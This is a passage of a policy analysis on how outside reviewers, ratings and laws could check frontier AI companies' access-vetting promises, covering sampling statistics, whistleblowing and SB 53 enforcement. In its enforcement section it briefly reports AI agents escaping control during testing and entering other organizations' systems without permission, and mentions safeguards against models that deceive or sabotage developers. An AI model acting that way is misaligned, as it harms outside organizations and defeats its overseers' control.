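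A reviewer with no such ties still has a reason to please the client if it wants to be rehired next year. Brundage and colleagues point out that making the fee independent of the result doesn't remove this incentive. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees raises doubts about the firm's independence, but there are so few frontier companies that a specialist auditor could easily exceed that share. A multi-year contract that the company couldn't end over an unwelcome finding would reduce the pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and AI companies without uniform rules, so a single evaluator may struggle to negotiate such terms.

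Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lowest, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and relies largely on the company's account of how the system works. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, but would probably miss problems elsewhere or a determined effort to hide them.

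An access review should use second-level methods, since its purpose is to compare policy with practice. It would probably cost less than a full audit because it covers only one part of the company's work. The two highest levels, which are meant to detect deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

The reviewer should give the full report to the board and write a summary for the public. The summary would state the scope, the number of files read, the breaches found, anything the company withheld and the level of assurance. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, but it could not rewrite the conclusions.

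Heavy redaction could trigger an independent review. Williams and Freund describe a similar rule at Anthropic, where an independent party reviews a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable" and the company considers the report significantly redacted. For access reviews, someone other than the company should decide whether the redactions are significant.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before the review which activities it will delay if it fails. A company that runs a verification program could stop admitting new members to the affected tier until the reviewer has retested the control. Existing members would keep their access unless the breach concerned them, so that defenders don't lose a tool because of a clerical failure.

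An annual review would suit most programs, with an extra one after a serious incident or when a much more capable model is added to a tier. Employees may behave better around a scheduled review, so reviewers should sample from the whole year. Their conclusion should list the models and filter settings it covers, because the company can change either after the review.

### What a random sample can and can't show

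Suppose a reviewer draws 60 approvals at random and finds that none broke the rules. If a share p of all approvals broke the rules, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 55% when p is 1%, 30% when p is 2%, and 5% when p is about 4.9%.

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is no higher than about 4.9%. The true rate may well be zero, but in a program with 3,000 approvals, the result is also compatible with almost 150 improper ones. With 300 clean files, the upper limit falls to about 1%, or 30 approvals. Dividing three by the number of clean files gives a good approximation of this limit.

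These limits hold only if the reviewer recognizes every breach in the sample. If the reviewer would miss half of them because the paperwork looks fine, the limit for 60 clean files roughly doubles to 9.7%. Finding a single breach among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%, even with perfect detection.

Random samples are good at finding common errors, such as staff forgetting to check certificates, but poor at finding rare favouritism. If five of the 3,000 approvals were favours to important customers, a random sample of 60 would miss all five about 90% of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them 59% of the time. The reviewer would have to read about 1,350 files to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

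Those five approvals could do more damage than 100 missing certificates, since an unqualified customer with many users may have got access to a powerful model because it spends a lot. The reviewer should read every exception and every approval of a large customer, investor or business partner. Reading 100 such files takes far less work than reading 1,350 at random and is much more likely to uncover approvals given as favours.

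The list of large customers should come from billing records, because an access team that had done a customer a favour might leave that customer off its own list. Checking approvals that overturned a refusal or went through unusually fast would also help. The reviewer must leave the results from all these files out of the estimate of the overall breach rate, because the files were not chosen at random.

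The reviewer needs a separate random sample of refusals to find qualified applicants whom the company wrongly turned away. If a tier has only a few dozen members, the reviewer can read everything.

### Internal audit, the board and employees

An internal audit team already knows the company's systems and can test a few approvals every week, while an outside reviewer visits once a year. Homewood and colleagues see internal and outside reviews as complementary, partly because the company can fix simple problems found internally before the more expensive outside review begins. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves.

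Internal auditors should report to a board committee, because otherwise the executive in charge of access would receive the criticism of their own department. The committee would also get a list of every exception and every time a manager overruled the vetting staff. It would set a deadline for fixing each problem the auditors found and keep the finding open until someone had tested the fix.

Employees can notice things that neither kind of auditor would. A member of the vetting team may know that an executive phoned to ask that a customer be approved, which leaves no record in the file. If that person reported the call, the reviewer would know which approval to examine.

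Anthropic has published part of its whistleblowing policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing, explains that the policy covers how people working for the company can report suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no admission rules, so the whistleblowing policy might not cover a complaint about an improper admission to the cybersecurity program. A company with an access commitment should name that commitment in its whistleblowing policy.

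Many employees will stay silent even if a reporting channel exists. Homewood and colleagues cite fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, worries about confidentiality agreements, and the wish to protect high pay as reasons. Employees whose pay depends on the company's value also have a financial reason not to delay a launch.

The dismissals at OpenAI may have increased these fears. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three former employees said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

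A company should therefore put in writing that staff may give the reviewer any record or information about access decisions, anonymously and without going through a manager. Dismissing anyone who has made a report should require a board member's approval. The number of reports would be a poor measure of compliance, since a company with none may have no problems or may have staff who are afraid to report them. An anonymous survey asking whether employees would feel safe reporting a breach could help distinguish the two.

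### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The records a reviewer needs are sensitive. Applicants to verification programs may submit passports, client contracts and security test reports, some of which could describe unfixed flaws. The company's notes may reveal how it detects forged documents.

Homewood and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. During a compliance review of cloud security, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration and later exploited it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. On-site rules like those in OpenAI's monitoring pilot would reduce this risk, especially if the company also logged every file reviewers opened and divided the evidence among them.

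Removing names from the files would protect applicants but would make favouritism almost impossible to find. Most of the review team could work with files that use codes instead of names, while one or two people check the names against lists of customers, investors and partners. Applicants should be told about this when they apply, and identity documents could stay hidden unless there is a specific reason to doubt who someone is.

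Publishing a full list of members would let competitors and journalists check for favouritism. A serious drawback is that attackers would also learn whose accounts are worth stealing. The company could instead name only the organizations that agree to be named and have the reviewer check the rest.

Small numbers can identify people too. If a tier has four members in the energy industry and the company reports revoking one's access for misuse, others in the industry may guess which member lost access. The company could combine small groups or delay the figure by a few months, as long as the reviewer sees the exact numbers on time.

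Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies may claim. A company can publish the number of exceptions and the share of independent researchers it turns away without revealing how its model works. It should be allowed to withhold its fraud detection methods without explanation, but if it withholds anything else, it should have to explain to the reviewer what harm publication would cause.

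## What laws and past commitments show about compliance

Outsiders can review a company's access decisions only if the company agrees, unless a law or public pressure leaves it little choice. AI companies have been making promises to governments since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well they keep them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion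 with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, the last company to sign, had the lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first seven did anyway. The study could not test what the companies would have done without the commitments, so a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies advertise those in any case.

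A low score is also hard to interpret, because it means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

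Two of the 30 indicators directly concern access. One is whether a company gives access to its weights only to staff who need it. The other is whether it shares information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the second, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No indicator covers which customers a company admits, because the White House didn't ask for a promise about that.

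Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done. An access commitment could easily include both.

### Seoul and the latest ratings

The promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 was easier to check, because it required them to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Not all of them complied. Twenty companies eventually signed, and in December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks, or 60%. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to publish a full framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

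A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting what others already do.

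The companies scored lowest in the areas where an outsider would need the most help. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. The scores measure how much a framework contains, not whether the company follows it.

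The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies' practices as well as their policies. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, supplementing public material with a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Change since winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
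|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | None | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Down | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | First rating | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. This may be partly because the experts had less evidence about them, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected to its grade, saying that the index isn't suited to its approach to developing models, which it lets users download and modify.

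Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards. A developer that releases its weights can do little to prevent this. But the indicator captures a real risk of open weights, so removing it would hide the most important difference between the companies' access regimes.

| Assessment | Items that bear on access | Items that mainly reward disclosure |
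|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Limits on staff access to weights; sharing information with government | Reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses |
| Stelling and colleagues | Measures to prevent misuse after release; who makes decisions | Openness about how the company manages risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Outside testing before release; support for external researchers; protection against harmful fine-tuning | Publishing system prompts and behaviour guidelines; answering the survey |

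None of the institute's indicators covers whether a company has admission criteria for restricted models, tells refused applicants why, or states when it will widen access. A company could therefore introduce an excellent access commitment and barely change its grade. Raters could fix this by adding a few questions that anyone can answer from public documents, such as whether the company publishes its admission criteria and the number of applicants it refuses.

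It is unclear how much ratings influence companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Meta's grade rose after it published a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines may also have prompted that change. Of the eight companies the institute had rated before, four received a lower grade and only one a higher one. The institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

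The evidence available to raters may also be shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier companies are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

### Which laws cover an access promise

Legislators have since made parts of these voluntary promises compulsory. The table compares three of the main laws with the White House accord of September 2026.

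| Instrument | Who is covered | What companies must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
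| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Their safety protocols | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Under the Code, a summary of the framework where needed to reduce risk | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
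| White House accord | Six signatories | Nothing | An auditor or evaluator the company works with, and its own board | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must explain how they will prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a company's framework promised to restrict a dangerous cybersecurity model to vetted organizations, breaking that promise could violate the law. A promise to answer refused applicants within ten days has little to do with catastrophes, so a company would have no legal reason to put it in the framework. SB 53 probably doesn't apply to the promise if it appears only on a help page.

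The public report that accompanies a new model must include any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use, but the company chooses those restrictions. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore loosen an access rule and wait up to 30 days to explain why.

Exactly what the law covers matters more for a company like OpenAI, which has a separate framework for legal requirements. Such a company should state which framework contains its access commitment and whether it considers that document binding under SB 53.

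Two other California measures, both introduced in 2025, concern AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 provides for auditors of AI systems to enroll with the state and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state authorize private bodies to certify AI models, which would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. Enrollment would make it easier to find an accountable auditor for a verification program. Certification could cover access only if the certifying body included admission rules in its standard.

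**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 and has the same limit, which is that the state can more easily enforce an access promise if it is in a company's safety protocol. The act's higher penalty for repeat violations could matter for an access program that makes many decisions a year. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028, and the lack of such a requirement is the clearest gap in California's law. An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its framework would examine access decisions only if the framework had rules about them.

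The European Union's Code of Practice deals with access more directly than the American laws do. Its examples of safety measures include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually as evidence comes in, and initially not offering the weights for download. Signatories may choose other measures, though.

Signatories of the Code must send their framework to the AI Office and assess at least once a year whether they have followed it, including any departures and the reasons for them. The AI Office may therefore learn that a company broke an access rule, while the public sees only a summary. The AI Act also applies to companies that don't sign the Code, which must show compliance another way.

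**The White House accord.** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of its board.

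Where the accord mentions access, it mainly means models getting into other people's systems, which it asks companies to prevent. It contains nothing about who may use a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, although the signatories will meet to develop standards. They could use those meetings to agree on how to vet applicants.

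Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Both companies sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so even if the six signatories later agreed on an access standard, it would leave out two important distributors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms for the industry as "police yourselves".

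The accord has the same main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. The reports go to the company's own board, and nobody has to tell the public whether the company kept its promises.

### Enforcement so far

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

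Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's argument that OpenAI appeared to have released a model without safeguards its own framework required. The group said a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model could also act independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

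Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so this remains an allegation that OpenAI disputes.

The dispute shows that compliance can depend on the meaning of a few words, even when a promise is legally binding. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so on its own reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that nobody could measure reliably. An access promise limited to "trusted" users or "significant" risks would lead to the same kind of argument. A company should publish any clarification before it applies the rule to a particular model, because a clarification issued with the release will look like an excuse even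 if it is sincere.

The July break-in at Hugging Face involved models still in internal testing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, though it had declined to support the bill until after the governor signed it. The extension would matter most for access by a company's own staff.

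State officials turned to other laws. In a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), officials from several states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the state's lawsuit. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents into other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that its conduct is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure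 counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks.

Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames an internal culture that he says puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either side's claims.

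The suit's first claim could be important for access commitments, even though the suit isn't about who may use OpenAI's models. Laws against misleading the public aren't limited to safety frameworks. If a company advertised strict vetting for a restricted model but admitted anyone who paid enough, an attorney general might bring a similar claim, wherever the company had made the promise. Florida had already accused OpenAI of deceptive practices in June, over the launch of ChatGPT (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

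California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. At that rate, 400 proven violations would equal the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the fines.

The European Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information without going to court first, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse or give misleading answers. It could request a company's vetting records to collect evidence, and the request would not imply a finding that the company did anything wrong.

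This takes specialist staff. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An office without such staff would struggle to tell from an account log whether a company had applied its admission criteria.

### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes broken promises may make it safest for companies to promise less. For example, a company that never promises to hear appeals can't be punished under it for ignoring them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

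Suppose a company considers promising in its framework to decide every appeal within ten working days. It expects 2,000 appeals a year and thinks it will miss the deadline in 1% of them (these numbers are invented). If a court treated each of the 20 late decisions as a separate violation of SB 53, the company could owe up to $20 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the company instead wrote that it "aims to decide appeals promptly", it would probably owe nothing. Its lawyers would recommend the vaguer wording, even if its staff intended to meet the deadline.

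There isn't yet good evidence that this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, but gave competitors' behaviour as the reason. OpenAI added its competitive exception in April 2025, before California had passed the law. The law's penalties are also modest. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the law's main duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small gives the company little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to delete it. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough to give a company a reason to do either.

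Ratings have the opposite effect. SaferAI gives companies credit for written commitments, so a company that deleted one would lose points. On its own, such a rating favours a company that promises a lot and does little, but a law against broken promises would make that strategy risky. The rating and the law work better together, provided the rating covers access. At present, a company could delete its access rules without losing much in any of the three assessments.

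Legislators could also reduce the incentive directly by setting minimum requirements. If every large developer had to publish admission criteria, give refused applicants a reason and name someone responsible for the decision, no company could avoid liability by leaving these things out of its commitments. The state wouldn't have to decide who gets access or what the criteria should be.

Penalties could also be lighter for honest mistakes. A company that found its 20 late appeals itself, reported them and decided them within a month might pay nothing, while one that hid them would face the full penalty. The old wording of a promise could remain binding for 60 days after a company announces a change, except in emergencies, so that companies can't delete a promise just before breaking it.
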